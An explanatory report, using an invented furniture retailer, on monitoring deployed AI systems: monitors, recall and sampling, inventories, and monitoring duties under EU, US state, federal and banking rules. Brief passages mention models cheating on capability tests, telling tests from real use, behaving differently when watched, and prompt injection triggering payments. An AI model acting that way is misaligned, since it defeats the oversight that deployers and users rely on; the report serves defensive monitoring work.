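# Continuous Risk Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems: What It Involves, How Coverage Is Measured and How Gaps Are Closed

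## What it means to monitor a deployed AI system

Monitoring a deployed AI system means collecting data on how it behaves in real use, examining that data for harm and failure, and acting on the findings. Engineers have monitored running software for decades, mostly for crashes and slow responses. AI systems need broader monitoring because their answers can get worse for months without triggering an error message.

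A model is a mathematical function that a computer has fitted to data. A deployed AI system is a model together with its software, tools and data, in at least partial real use, including use inside the company that built it. Suppose a furniture retailer puts an AI system on its website to handle complaints. A language model writes the replies. The system also includes a chat window, the order database, a copy of the refund policy and a connection to the payment system that lets the software issue refunds. If someone loads last year's refund policy, customers get wrong answers even though the model is working correctly.

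The payment connection makes this system an agent, which is an AI system that takes actions through tools, such as running code or sending messages, over many steps. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) treats this ability to act directly on connected systems as the important difference between agents and earlier generative AI. An agent that misapplies the refund policy pays out money, perhaps hundreds of times before anyone checks, whereas a chatbot that gets the policy wrong only misleads the customer.

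The retailer is the agent's deployer, the organisation that uses an AI system in its own work. It bought the agent from a provider, the organisation that supplies the system. Neither sees everything, since the provider knows when it changed the model and the retailer knows which refunds were wrong. Bengio and colleagues find that responsibility for agents is spread across developers, deployers, cloud platforms and open-source projects, and conclude that none of them can make an agent reliable and secure alone.

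### Logs, uptime checks and audits

Active monitoring means collecting and examining data from real use according to a plan, with someone responsible for acting on the findings. The retailer may wrongly believe it already does this.

An organization may keep a copy of every conversation with its AI system, but stored logs are evidence that nobody has looked at yet. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026), a review of 94 academic and industry sources, distinguishes collecting signals, which makes evidence available, from the later step of judging it.

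Naveed and colleagues explain that an AI system can stay available and return technically valid responses while its accuracy, fairness or safety deteriorates. For example, an agent might grant refunds after 60 days when the policy allows 30. If it responds promptly and in good English, a dashboard that shows whether the server is up won't reveal the fault. Complaints won't either, since few customers complain about a refund they weren't entitled to.

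A yearly audit comes closer to monitoring. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as a formal review of whether an organisation or system complies with relevant standards, policies or procedures, and system monitoring as inspecting systems while they are running. An auditor who visits in March cannot see a fault that begins in April, but can check whether the monitoring works.

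### The chain of steps

Monitoring starts with an inventory, a maintained list of the organisation's deployed AI systems that records an owner and a risk level for each. The retailer's inventory should include the complaints agent, the warehouse's stock forecaster and the tool the personnel department is trying out on job applications. A system missing from the list will probably not be monitored.

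The next step is logging. For an agent, the useful unit is the trace, a linked record of one task's inputs, outputs, tool calls, results, times and versions. Reviewing only the last reply can miss pointless loops, half-finished work or unsafe steps, even when the reply is satisfactory. For example, a customer may receive the correct refund while the trace shows that the agent opened three other customers' orders.

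A monitor is a rule, statistical test, classifier (a model that sorts items into classes) or language model that examines records or live traffic and flags items that may be harmful or faulty. For example, a rule might flag any refund larger than the price of the order, and a language model might read whole conversations and judge whether the agent promised something the policy forbids. Offline monitors examine records after the event, while blocking monitors can stop an action before it takes effect. The retailer would want a blocking monitor for large payments but could use an offline one to detect rudeness. Other monitors look for drift, a change over time in a system's inputs or in how inputs relate to correct outputs. Drift can make the system less reliable.

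A person then reads the flagged traces and decides what happened. According to Naveed and colleagues, detection and alerting are now largely automated, but setting up monitors and investigating their findings still take a good deal of human work. The most common difficulty, reported in 31 of their sources, is tracing a fault to its cause. A wrong refund could come from the model, the policy file or the order database, and a reviewer can't tell which from the flag alone.

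Response means changing something, so sending an alert does not count. The retailer can correct the policy file, return to an earlier model version, or block the agent from making payments until someone has found the fault.

The last part of monitoring is checking that the monitoring itself works. A monitor that has crashed raises no flags, so the crash can look the same as a day without problems. One way to catch this is a seeded test, in which staff place a known bad example in real traffic and see whether the monitoring detects it. These checks are easy to leave out. The six stages in the review by Naveed and colleagues (define, observe, detect, notify, analyse, respond) begin with a system that somebody already knows about and end with the response, so they omit both the inventory and the checks, where failures trigger no alert.

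### What a monitor catches and what it misses

Suppose the retailer's agent handles 10,000 conversations in a month and makes an improper promise in 100 of them. A monitor checks all 10,000 and flags 80 of the bad ones, so its recall, the share of harmful or faulty items that it flags, is 80 per cent. It also flags 198 of the 9,900 sound conversations by mistake, so its false positive rate, the share of harmless items that it flags, is 2 per cent. Even at this low rate, about seven in ten of the 278 flags that reviewers have to read are false alarms, because sound conversations are so much more common than bad ones. The retailer can set the monitor to flag less readily, which shortens the review queue but usually lowers recall.

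Now suppose that reading every conversation costs too much, so the monitor examines one in ten, chosen at random. That share is the sampling rate. The monitor will examine about ten of the 100 bad conversations and flag about eight. Its recall on the conversations it examines is still 80 per cent, but about 92 bad conversations go unflagged, so a recall figure means little without the sampling rate.

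Recall is also hard to establish, since nobody has a full list of what the monitor missed. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had this problem with a monitor for models that cheat on its capability tests. Staff revised the monitor several times to reduce false positives, then estimated how much cheating it misses by running it on examples they had identified by hand. They still describe their counts as lower bounds. It is sensible to treat counts of flags from a deployed system the same way, because a hand-made collection contains only the kinds of failure that somebody has already noticed.

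Coverage is a broader measure. It is the share of what an organisation should monitor (systems, traffic, time or kinds of risk) that it does monitor. The rest is a monitoring gap. If the retailer runs a second agent on its telephone line and does not monitor it, recall measured on the website will not reflect that gap.

### Why testing before release is not enough

The retailer will presumably test its agent before launch, and it should, because testing can find faults before they reach customers. But testing has limits, and better tests remove only some of them.

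One is that outputs vary. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) point out that an AI system may behave differently, sometimes vastly so, under the same input conditions, so passing a test once is weak evidence about the next thousand attempts. If the agent goes wrong in one conversation out of 2,000, a trial of 200 conversations will miss the fault about nine times in ten. At 10,000 conversations a month, the retailer should expect the fault about five times a month.

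Conditions of use also differ from test conditions, and go on changing. The retailer starts selling mattresses, which have their own return rules. The provider swaps in a new model. Customers learn which stories earn a refund. In the Safety Report, Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap" between results before release and behaviour in the world, and cite two studies that make it concrete. In one, language models that researchers had tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice, yet scored about the same on benchmarks (standard tests) as more reliable versions. The other, in a medical setting, covered more than 300,000 real interactions, and models with strong benchmark results still gave some clinically unsafe or ambiguous answers. (The 300,000 is the size of the sample, not the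 number of bad answers.)

The third limit is that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, as Bengio and colleagues report in the same work, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release. Rao and colleagues infer, more cautiously, that such models may behave differently once deployed. Data from real use partly solve this problem because they capture the behaviour that matters. But a model might also behave differently when monitored, and Rao and colleagues list deceptive behaviour among the barriers to security monitoring.

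Monitoring and testing are complementary. An offline monitor finds harm only after it has happened, but what it finds can become new test cases.

### What practitioners told NIST

NIST AI 800-4, by Rao and colleagues, was released in March 2026 and is the broadest attempt so far to ask practitioners what makes monitoring difficult. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three online workshops in April and May 2025: one for 33 federal specialists, one for 26 experts from universities, companies and civil society, and one with 157 attendees. These figures, from the report's appendix, add up to 216, but the appendix also gives a total of over 250. Rao and colleagues put the number of outside experts at about 200. Staff also gathered 87 papers, starting from 23 and following citations and attendees' suggestions. Two reviewers sorted the workshop statements by theme, and the team sorted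 excerpts from the papers the same way.

This is good evidence of what informed people worry about, but it does not measure how often monitoring fails. The material ends in mid-2025, and companies kept deploying more agents into 2026.

The sorting produced six categories of monitoring. The right-hand column below applies each one to the invented retailer.

| Category | What it asks | One measurement for the complaints agent |
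|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Share of refunds that follow the policy, from a weekly hand-checked sample |
| Operational | Is the service steady across its infrastructure? | Minutes of downtime per month |
| Human factors | Are outputs good and clear to the people who use them? | Share of customers who ask for a human after the agent's answer |
| Security | Can attackers abuse the system? | Number of payments that follow a message with planted instructions |
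| Compliance | Does the system keep to laws, standards and policies? | Share of conversations that break the model supplier's usage policy |
| Large-scale impacts | Does the system do people good or harm more widely? | Difference in refusal rates between native and non-native writers |

The categories overlap, as Rao and colleagues acknowledge. A message that tricks the agent into paying is both a security problem and a failure of function. Workshop attendees focused more on human factors, while the literature focuses more on security. Rao and colleagues suggest that researchers may have neglected human factors.

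Their main finding across all six is a lack of trusted methods and standards. Attendees had no standard for judging their own monitoring and no vetted list of outside tools. "It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how," one said. Others did not know what to do after finding an anomaly. Part of the trouble is that good measurements depend on the use. For example, a check on refunds does not help a hospital that sorts patients by urgency. Other obstacles include cost, privacy, a shortage of trained staff, scattered logs, employees' use of AI tools on personal accounts, and the difficulty of detecting drift.

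The later review by Naveed and colleagues supports the complaint about methods. Of the 78 sources that present a monitoring approach or tool, 45 offer no formal evaluation, 24 report tests offline or under controlled conditions, and only nine report an evaluation in live production. A deployer who buys a monitoring product is therefore, more often than not, relying on the vendor's claims about how well it works. None of the review's 94 sources covers all five layers of a system: the incoming data, the model, the agent's steps, the servers and the business that uses the results.

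The two works place different emphasis on standards. Missing standards appear as a challenge in only nine of Naveed and colleagues' sources, while unclear responsibilities and gaps in skills appear in 30. People at a workshop run by a standards agency may well think of standards first. For the retailer, a published standard would do little good while nobody is responsible for the agent.

Rao and colleagues leave open who should monitor a deployed system and who should fix the problems found. Rules partly settle this for some deployers, including US federal agencies. Elsewhere, the retailer and its provider can each assume that the other is monitoring. What to monitor is also an open question. Attendees asked whether effort should depend on the level of risk or the particular use, and when an AI feature in an ordinary commercial product is too minor to need its own monitoring. NIST's web summary,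 *New Report*, also lists the relationship between monitoring and auditing as unsettled.

One attendee asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" Naveed and colleagues' partial answer is that the right frequency depends on how soon the evidence arrives, how severe a failure would be, what the checking costs and how much judgement it takes. By that standard, the retailer should check large refunds as the agent issues them. But the retailer needs months of conversations to tell whether the agent turns away non-native writers more often, so checking for that every minute would not help.

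## Which systems must be monitored under current rules

Suppose the furniture retailer operates in the European Union. EU law will eventually require it to monitor only one of the three AI systems in its inventory, the tool that the personnel department is trying out on job applications. The complaints agent must make clear to customers that they are dealing with an AI system. EU law imposes no duties for the warehouse's stock forecaster.

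Elsewhere, too, lawmakers and regulators require monitoring only for some systems, chosen by their use, by the kind of organisation that runs them or by the power of the underlying model. They leave the rest to each organisation's judgement.

### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The AI Act is the EU's general law on AI. It bans a few practices, sets detailed requirements for high-risk systems and imposes disclosure duties on a further group that includes chatbots. It sets no obligations for all other systems, according to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*. While preparing the proposal, officials estimated that these other systems would make up 85 per cent of the total. They made this estimate before chatbots and agents became common, so it is a poor guide to today's share, but it shows that the drafters expected the Act to set no obligations for most systems.

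A system can be high-risk because of its use or because of the product it belongs to. Annex III of the Act lists the uses, which include employment, education, law enforcement, migration and access to essential services. Annex I lists EU product-safety laws. An AI system can be high-risk if it is a safety component of a product covered by one of those laws, or is such a product itself, as some medical software is.

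Providers have the main monitoring duty. *Article 72*, in the European Commission's amended text, requires providers of high-risk systems to collect, document and analyse data on performance "actively and systematically" throughout a system's lifetime. The data may come from deployers or other sources, and must let the provider judge whether the system still meets the Act's requirements, such as those on data quality, logging and human oversight. Where relevant, the provider must also analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems. This would matter if the recruitment tool's rankings fed a second system that booked the interviews.

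A provider that only waits for complaints probably isn't monitoring actively. Article 72 sets no sampling rate, frequency or minimum recall, so it is harder to say how much monitoring is enough. It requires monitoring in proportion to the technology and the risks. The provider must write a monitoring plan and include it in the system's technical documentation. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to adopt guidance on these plans, with a template.

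Deployers have a lighter duty. Under *Article 26*, the retailer would have to monitor the recruitment tool according to the provider's instructions for use and pass relevant information back to the provider. It must also assign human oversight to competent people. If it has reason to think the tool presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the national authority without undue delay.

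The weak point is the reliance on the provider's instructions. A careful provider might tell the retailer to compare rejection rates across age groups every month, but if a careless one writes only that users should watch for unusual results, the retailer could follow the instructions while doing very little.

Deployers must keep a high-risk system's logs for at least six months, unless other law, especially data-protection law, provides otherwise. This applies only to logs under their control. The same limit applies to the provider's duty to keep logs, which Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces. If a cloud company holds the logs and neither the provider nor the deployer controls them, perhaps neither has to keep them. The retailer would benefit from settling in the contract who must keep the logs.

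The rules also include exemptions. Police forces do not have to hand over sensitive operational data. Financial institutions that follow the governance rules in EU financial law count as having met the deployer's monitoring duty. People who use AI for purely personal purposes have no deployer duties. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that releasing a high-risk system as open source does not exempt it.

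### When the EU duties begin

The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, but days earlier an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed most of them. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains in its recitals that technical standards and national supervisory bodies were late, which made compliance more burdensome than expected.

The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now lists 2 December 2027 as the date for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 as the date for AI in the products under Annex I. The earlier date applies to the recruitment tool.

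Article 72 starts to apply before the test for whether a system is high-risk. The amended text in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* postpones only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain that test, the requirements for high-risk systems and the duties of providers and deployers, including Article 26. Articles 72 and 73, on monitoring and incident reports, are in Chapter IX, which keeps the general start date of 2 August 2026.

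On a literal reading, the provider's monitoring duty already applies, so a law meant to give providers more time may have shortened the deadline for some. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"*, an entry in a tracker of new regulation, lists the duty as already applying to one group of Annex I products and describes the start date as brought forward.

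The problem with the literal reading is that Article 72 monitoring checks compliance with requirements that do not apply yet, on systems that the Act's test does not yet classify as high-risk. The Commission's timeline mentions only the later dates for high-risk systems. The duty seems more likely to take practical effect from those dates, but a provider with a product on the market has some reason to start collecting data now. A provider that waits for the Commission's template may have only three months between its publication and the Annex III deadline.

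For some products, product-specific law will set the duties. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* provides for further legal acts that will apply by 2 August 2028 and must reflect the AI Act's articles on logs, monitoring and incident reports.

Older systems are a larger gap. The Act applies to high-risk systems that were on the market before the start date only if someone significantly modifies them. That cut-off has moved to match the new deadlines, according to *Digital Omnibus AI*, a guide by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, though the Commission's answer on this point still gives the old dates. A recruitment tool launched in November 2027 could therefore run for years without any monitoring duty under the Act, as long as its design doesn't change significantly. Systems for public authorities lose this exemption in 2030.

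Enforcement will also take time to develop. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, written after the amendment, found that a year after the deadline for appointing authorities, only a limited number of member states had told the Commission which one would be their single point of contact.

### Deadlines for reporting serious incidents

Monitoring has legal consequences when it reveals a serious incident. The Act uses that term for death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. If the retailer found that its recruitment tool had been unlawfully rejecting older applicants, that could be a breach of those laws, and the retailer would have to inform the provider immediately, then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

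The European Commission's text of *Article 73* requires the provider to report to the authority in the country where the incident happened. The provider must report as soon as it establishes a link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider may submit an incomplete report first if it follows up with a complete one.

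These periods run from the date of awareness. If the tool began rejecting older applicants in January and nobody noticed until June, the 15 days start in June. The deadline limits the time between noticing the problem and reporting it, but not the five months before anyone noticed, so its value depends on how well the provider and deployer monitor the tool.

After reporting an incident, the provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. During the investigation, it must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could obscure the cause. Engineers may want to replace the faulty version immediately, so it is sensible to keep a copy of it and its logs.

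If the deployer cannot reach the provider, the provider's reporting duties pass to the deployer. The Commission's draft guidance counts a provider as unreachable if it does not answer within 24 hours, according to the law firm Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked*. The Commission opened a consultation on that draft in September 2025 and had not published a final version by the time of the Future of Privacy Forum's review.

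### General-purpose models and developers' internal use

The retailer's complaints agent is not high-risk, but the company that built its language model may still have duties under the AI Act. The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, and stricter ones for the most advanced, which it treats as posing systemic risk. Providers of these advanced models must assess and reduce that risk, and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office and national authorities. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance* distinguishes this reporting duty from the one for high-risk systems.

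The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, offers a voluntary way to meet these obligations. Its safety and security chapter commits signatories to monitoring after release to check whether a model's systemic risks are still acceptable. Most of the relevant providers have signed, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, and the Commission has been able to enforce the underlying duties since 2 August 2026.

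This does little for the retailer, because a provider that monitors for large-scale cyberattacks or loss of control has no reason to check whether one customer's agent is misapplying a refund policy.

*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues) reports that leading developers use new models internally for weeks or months before a possible release. The paper's example is Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking-related abilities, which Anthropic had available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. Rules that apply only once a model is sold would not cover this period.

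California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its strictest requirements apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is similar and takes effect in January 2027. According to Maheshwari and colleagues, both laws and the EU Code require developers to plan how they will manage risks from internal use, carry out the plan, and report on their safeguards and the risks that remain.

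SB 53 requires large developers to send California's emergency-services office a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report safety incidents.

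A duty to plan and report is weaker than a duty to monitor. Neither law specifies how much internal traffic a developer must examine, although a developer that promises in its plan to examine everything its internal agents do must keep that promise. The laws also focus on catastrophes. SB 53's definition requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, so a developer's own recruitment tool could treat applicants unfairly for years without coming close to meeting it.

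Reports may cover even fewer systems. Maheshwari and colleagues suggest that they can generally focus on the most capable or highest-risk internal model. This keeps reports manageable, but a developer that monitored only the models it reported on would miss older ones, which may have wide access to company systems.

Developers can separate legal requirements from voluntary policy in different ways. Anthropic publishes a Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with SB 53 and other rules, and keeps a separate Responsible Scaling Policy that sets out what it thinks good practice should be. Both deal with severe risks, such as help with biological weapons or sabotage by AI systems, so documents of this kind are not enough to establish whether a company monitors all its deployed systems.

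### United States federal agencies

Federal agencies have a broader duty to list their AI systems than to monitor them. Both duties come from *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), a memorandum that the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) numbers M-25-21. It covers new and existing AI that executive agencies develop, use or buy. Agencies must publish an inventory of their AI uses at least once a year, according to the law firm Hunton's *OMB issues revised policies on AI use and procurement by federal agencies*.

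Federal agencies must monitor an AI system only if it is "high-impact". Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* describes these systems as AI that could have significant effects, particularly when its outputs are a basis for consequential decisions about people's rights, opportunities, safety or access to services. Mondaq's *Watch what the federal government does, not what it says* counts seven minimum practices for them, including testing before use, an impact assessment and ongoing monitoring. Agencies had 365 days to document compliance, according to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*, so the deadline passed in April 2026. If an agency cannot reduce a system's risk properly, it must stop using the system.

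The memorandum does not apply to AI in national security systems, which other policies govern, or to most AI for basic and applied research. Agencies can also waive the minimum practices for a system, though they must track waivers, report them to OMB and disclose them publicly.

M-25-21 appears to still be in force. In August 2026, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human-resources agency, issued advice on how to apply it. In October, FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* (2026) reported that the Department of Homeland Security had revised its own AI directive partly to match it.

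In both documents, much depends on local decisions. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026) reports that OPM told agencies that several uses of AI in hiring, including evaluating applicants and reviewing files before an offer, are generally not high-impact. M-25-21 lists federal employment decisions among the uses that agencies should presume to be high-impact, but the presumption depends on whether the AI output is a "principal basis" for the decision. OPM argues that the output usually is not, provided an official independently reviews the supporting data and evaluates the reasoning before adopting the result.

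So a federal agency might use much the same recruitment tool as the retailer, on many more applicants, and have no duty under M-25-21 to monitor it. The EU rules normally class such a tool as high-risk because of its use, although a provider can argue for an exception if the tool performs only a narrow or preparatory task and does not profile people.

Homeland Security's new directive lets the department's chief AI officer waive any of the directive's requirements, including its prohibitions. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group, told FedScoop that such a waiver needs no independent review, no notice to Congress or the public and no end date. Under the directive, waivers must be consistent with government-wide policy, so the duty to monitor high-impact AI should still apply. Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center, a legal institute, doubts that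 this condition will restrain an officer who wants to justify a waiver.

### Banks

Banks in the United States have kept inventories of their models and monitored them for much longer. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance on "model risk" in 2011. People still cite the Federal Reserve's version, SR 11-7, as the template for AI governance.

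The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, replaced it on 17 April 2026. The OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation adopted the same text.

The Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* treats a model as a complex quantitative method that turns data into estimates, such as a credit score. It describes keeping an inventory of models in use or under development as common industry practice. Ongoing monitoring means checking whether a model still performs as expected when products, customers, data or market conditions change. Banks should also monitor models from outside suppliers, even if the supplier keeps the code secret.

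Its treatment of minor models is the most useful part for anyone designing a monitoring policy. A bank may decide that a model is immaterial because little depends on it, but the bank still identifies the model, monitors its performance, and watches for conditions that could make it material.

But supervisors will not criticise a bank simply for departing from the guidance, though they can act if poor model management leads to a breach of law or an unsafe practice. The agencies expect the guidance to matter mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

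The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because the agencies consider them new and quickly changing. A bank that replaces a statistical credit model with a language-model agent therefore moves from a system the guidance covers to one it doesn't, even if the agent is harder to predict. The agencies say that a bank's own risk management should determine the controls for such tools. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticizes this approach for leaving bankers to sort out the hardest cases alone. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the agencies planned in April to ask for information on banks' use of AI, including agents.

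### Voluntary standards

An organisation that none of these rules cover can still adopt a standard voluntarily. The best-known American one is NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, from 2023, which groups its recommendations under four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. It recommends that organisations keep an inventory of AI systems, with resources set by their risk priorities, and plan how they will monitor systems after deployment, but it does not specify which monitors to use. Three years later, NIST published Rao and colleagues' finding that practitioners still lack trusted methods.

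ISO/IEC 42001, also from 2023, is an international standard for AI management systems, the policies, roles and procedures an organisation uses to run its AI work. Unlike the NIST framework, it allows for certification by an outside auditor, and Anthropic, for example, holds a certificate. The standard includes controls on monitoring and event logs, but the organisation defines the scope of its management system and justifies which controls it applies. A certificate is evidence that the organisation has a process, but customers should ask which systems are in scope because it may not cover, for example, a tool that one department bought last month.

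### Should the duty to monitor depend on risk?

Nearly all these rules match duties to risk, and there is a good case for that. If the stock forecaster makes a mistake, the retailer orders too many sofas. Monitoring takes reviewers' time and computing power, and often means reading what customers wrote. Reviewers who spend hours on the forecaster have less time for the agent that can pay out money. Heavy duties can also discourage the use of helpful systems. Adam Starr, OPM's chief information officer, says that "overly cautious" agencies were treating any use of AI in hiring as high-impact.

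An organisation has to classify a system before it has much evidence from real use, and the classification determines whether anyone collects that evidence. If the retailer wrongly puts a harmful system in the lowest class, it will have no monitoring data to reveal the mistake.

The people who classify systems also have a reason to choose the lower class, because the higher one gives them more work. Quinn Anex-Ries, also of the Center for Democracy & Technology, welcomes the clear instructions in OPM's guidance but objects to how it treats applicant evaluations. An AI summary or recommendation can strongly influence who gets a job even if an official makes the final decision. He told FedScoop that a number of agencies have used similar reasoning in their inventories to keep tools out of the high-impact class. His account is evidence of a pattern in how agencies classify, but it does not establish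 how many of the excluded tools cause harm, which would be hard to find out without monitoring.

The EU amendment gives providers some of the same discretion. An AI component now counts as a safety component only if the provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health or safety. The amendment excludes components meant solely for purposes such as convenience, automation or efficiency. This saves providers a lot of paperwork for products such as a smart oven's recipe assistant, but a component can endanger people even if safety is not its purpose.

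A correct classification can also go out of date when a system's use changes. Homeland Security's new directive encourages its components to share AI models, and Bowman worries that one office will reuse a model that another office reviewed for a different mission. The same could happen within the retailer, without anything in the software showing it. If the retailer let the complaints agent assess whether customers can afford to pay in instalments, the agent would be judging creditworthiness, a high-risk use under Annex III.

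These objections are convincing against leaving a class of systems unmonitored, but much less so against monitoring some systems less than others. The bank guidance offers a workable compromise, which is to keep every system on the list, check the minor ones lightly, and look for signs that they have become important. For the forecaster, that might mean comparing its predictions with sales each month and asking its owner twice a year whether anyone has found a new use for it. For some very small AI features, even this would be excessive, and an annual look at the inventory entry would be enough.

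### Does any rule require monitoring of every system?

| Rule | Who must act, and for which systems | What it requires | Status in December 2026 | Main omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 72 and 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Lifetime monitoring under a plan; incident reports within 2, 10 or 15 days | On a literal reading, applicable since August 2026; the high-risk rules they depend on start in December 2027 or August 2028 | Systems that are not high-risk; most older systems until significantly modified |
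| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Deployers of high-risk systems | Monitoring according to the instructions; suspension if there is a risk; logs for at least six months | Starts in December 2027 or August 2028 | As above; logs outside the deployer's control |
| EU Code of Practice | Signatories with the most advanced general-purpose models | Monitoring of systemic risks after release | Voluntary; underlying duties enforceable since August 2026 | Ordinary faults in systems built on the models |
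| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models, chiefly large ones | Plans and reports on severe risks, including internal use; incident reports | SB 53 in force; RAISE starts in January 2027 | Lesser harms; any fixed level of monitoring |
| OMB M-25-21 | US federal agencies, for high-impact AI | Ongoing monitoring; a public inventory of AI uses generally | In force | National security systems; uses that agencies do not class as high-impact |
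| SR 26-2 | US banks, mainly those above $30 billion in assets | Inventory and ongoing monitoring, lighter for minor models | Current guidance, not enforceable | Generative and agentic AI |
| NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 | Any organisation that adopts them | Inventory or management process, with monitoring | Voluntary | Systems outside the scope that the organisation chooses |

None of these rules requires an organisation to monitor every AI system it has deployed. SR 26-2 comes closest in design, because it calls for some attention even to immaterial models, but it is unenforceable and leaves out chatbots and agents. An organisation that wants complete coverage has to require it in its own policy. For the retailer, that choice matters most for the complaints agent, which can pay out money and which none of these rules requires it to monitor.

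## Finding every deployed system and logging what it does

The retailer has to find every AI system it runs before it can monitor them all. Its inventory contains only the systems people remembered to report, so the retailer needs to compare it regularly with records kept for other reasons, such as bills and network logs. Each system also needs a log detailed enough for a reviewer to work out what happened.

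### What counts as one entry

One language model may serve both the complaints agent and a tool that writes product descriptions. If the inventory lists only models, they share one entry, even though the agent can pay out money and the tool can at worst write an inaccurate description. If it lists every component separately, the complaints agent alone would take up a dozen entries, most of them with no obvious owner.

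A workable rule is to create one entry for each system that has its own purpose and permissions. The entry lists the system's models, tools and data pipelines (the software that gathers and prepares its inputs) as components, so when a provider replaces a model, the retailer can search for every entry that uses it. A pipeline needs its own entry only if it makes judgements itself, for example by estimating a customer's age. An agent gets one entry however many copies of it are running.

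The entry for the complaints agent might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose and users | Answers complaints on the website; customers |
| Owner and deputy | Head of customer service; shift manager |
| Risk level and reason | High on the retailer's own scale, because it pays refunds |
| Components | Model and version, refund policy file, order database |
| Permissions | Reads orders; pays refunds up to €200 |
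| Technical identifiers | API key 14, server address, agent identifier |
| Logs | Where they are, how long they last, who may read them |
| Monitors | Refund rule (blocking), conversation reviewer (offline), date of last seeded test |
| Status | Live; next review in March |

The technical identifiers are easy to leave out, but without them nobody can match the entry to a line on a bill or in a network log.

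No system should go live without a named owner and a working monitor. The retailer can enforce this through its API keys, the codes that let software call a model. It issues a key only after the system's entry is complete and its monitor has flagged a seeded test. Each key expires after a year, so a system whose owner has left the company will come up for review.

If getting an access key takes weeks, staff will find ways around the process. A low-risk tool should need only a short form and a basic check, and should get its key within a day or so.

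### Searching for systems that nobody reported

Security teams have the same problem with computers, and a US federal rule offers a good model. *BOD 23-01*, a binding directive from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), requires civilian federal agencies to run an automated search for devices on their networks every seven days, and to be able to start an extra search within 72 hours of a request. Agencies must also track how often they search and what share of their devices they reach. CISA (2022) recommended the same standards to all other organisations when it issued the directive.

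BOD 23-01 appears to still be in force. In June 2026, CISA (2026) issued a new directive on security updates. According to ExecutiveGov, it revokes two earlier directives, neither of which is BOD 23-01.

However, its scope is too narrow for AI. It leaves out short-lived assets such as containers (packages of software that may start, do one job and disappear), where agents often run. It also leaves out online software managed by another company, through which many AI features arrive. An organisation can copy the weekly routine and the way coverage is measured, but it has to search more widely.

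A sensible place to start is the retailer's firewall log, which records the outside addresses its computers contact. An engineer can keep a list of AI suppliers' addresses and look for machines that contact them without a matching inventory entry. This usually doesn't show what the connection is for, and it misses models that run on the retailer's own machines.

The next step is to check login and API key records. The company's login system shows which AI services staff use and which outside applications have permission to read company files. Each supplier's console lists the API keys, usually with their creators and last use. Every key should belong to one inventory entry, because programs that share a key look like one system.

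Bills come later than network records but can show how much a system matters. An API key with charges of €20 in May and €4,000 in June probably no longer belongs to an experiment. The engineer should check invoices, cloud bills and expense claims, though free tools won't appear in any of them.

Searching the company's code for AI suppliers' libraries, model names and prompt files can find a system before it launches. The search also turns up abandoned experiments, so someone has to check which code is running.

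The last step is to read software vendors' release notes and feature lists, and contract notices can help too. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that when businesses add a new company to handle their data, they have to notify their own customers and update contracts. If the retailer's helpdesk vendor sends such a notice naming an AI company, the vendor has probably added an AI feature.

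### When two lists disagree

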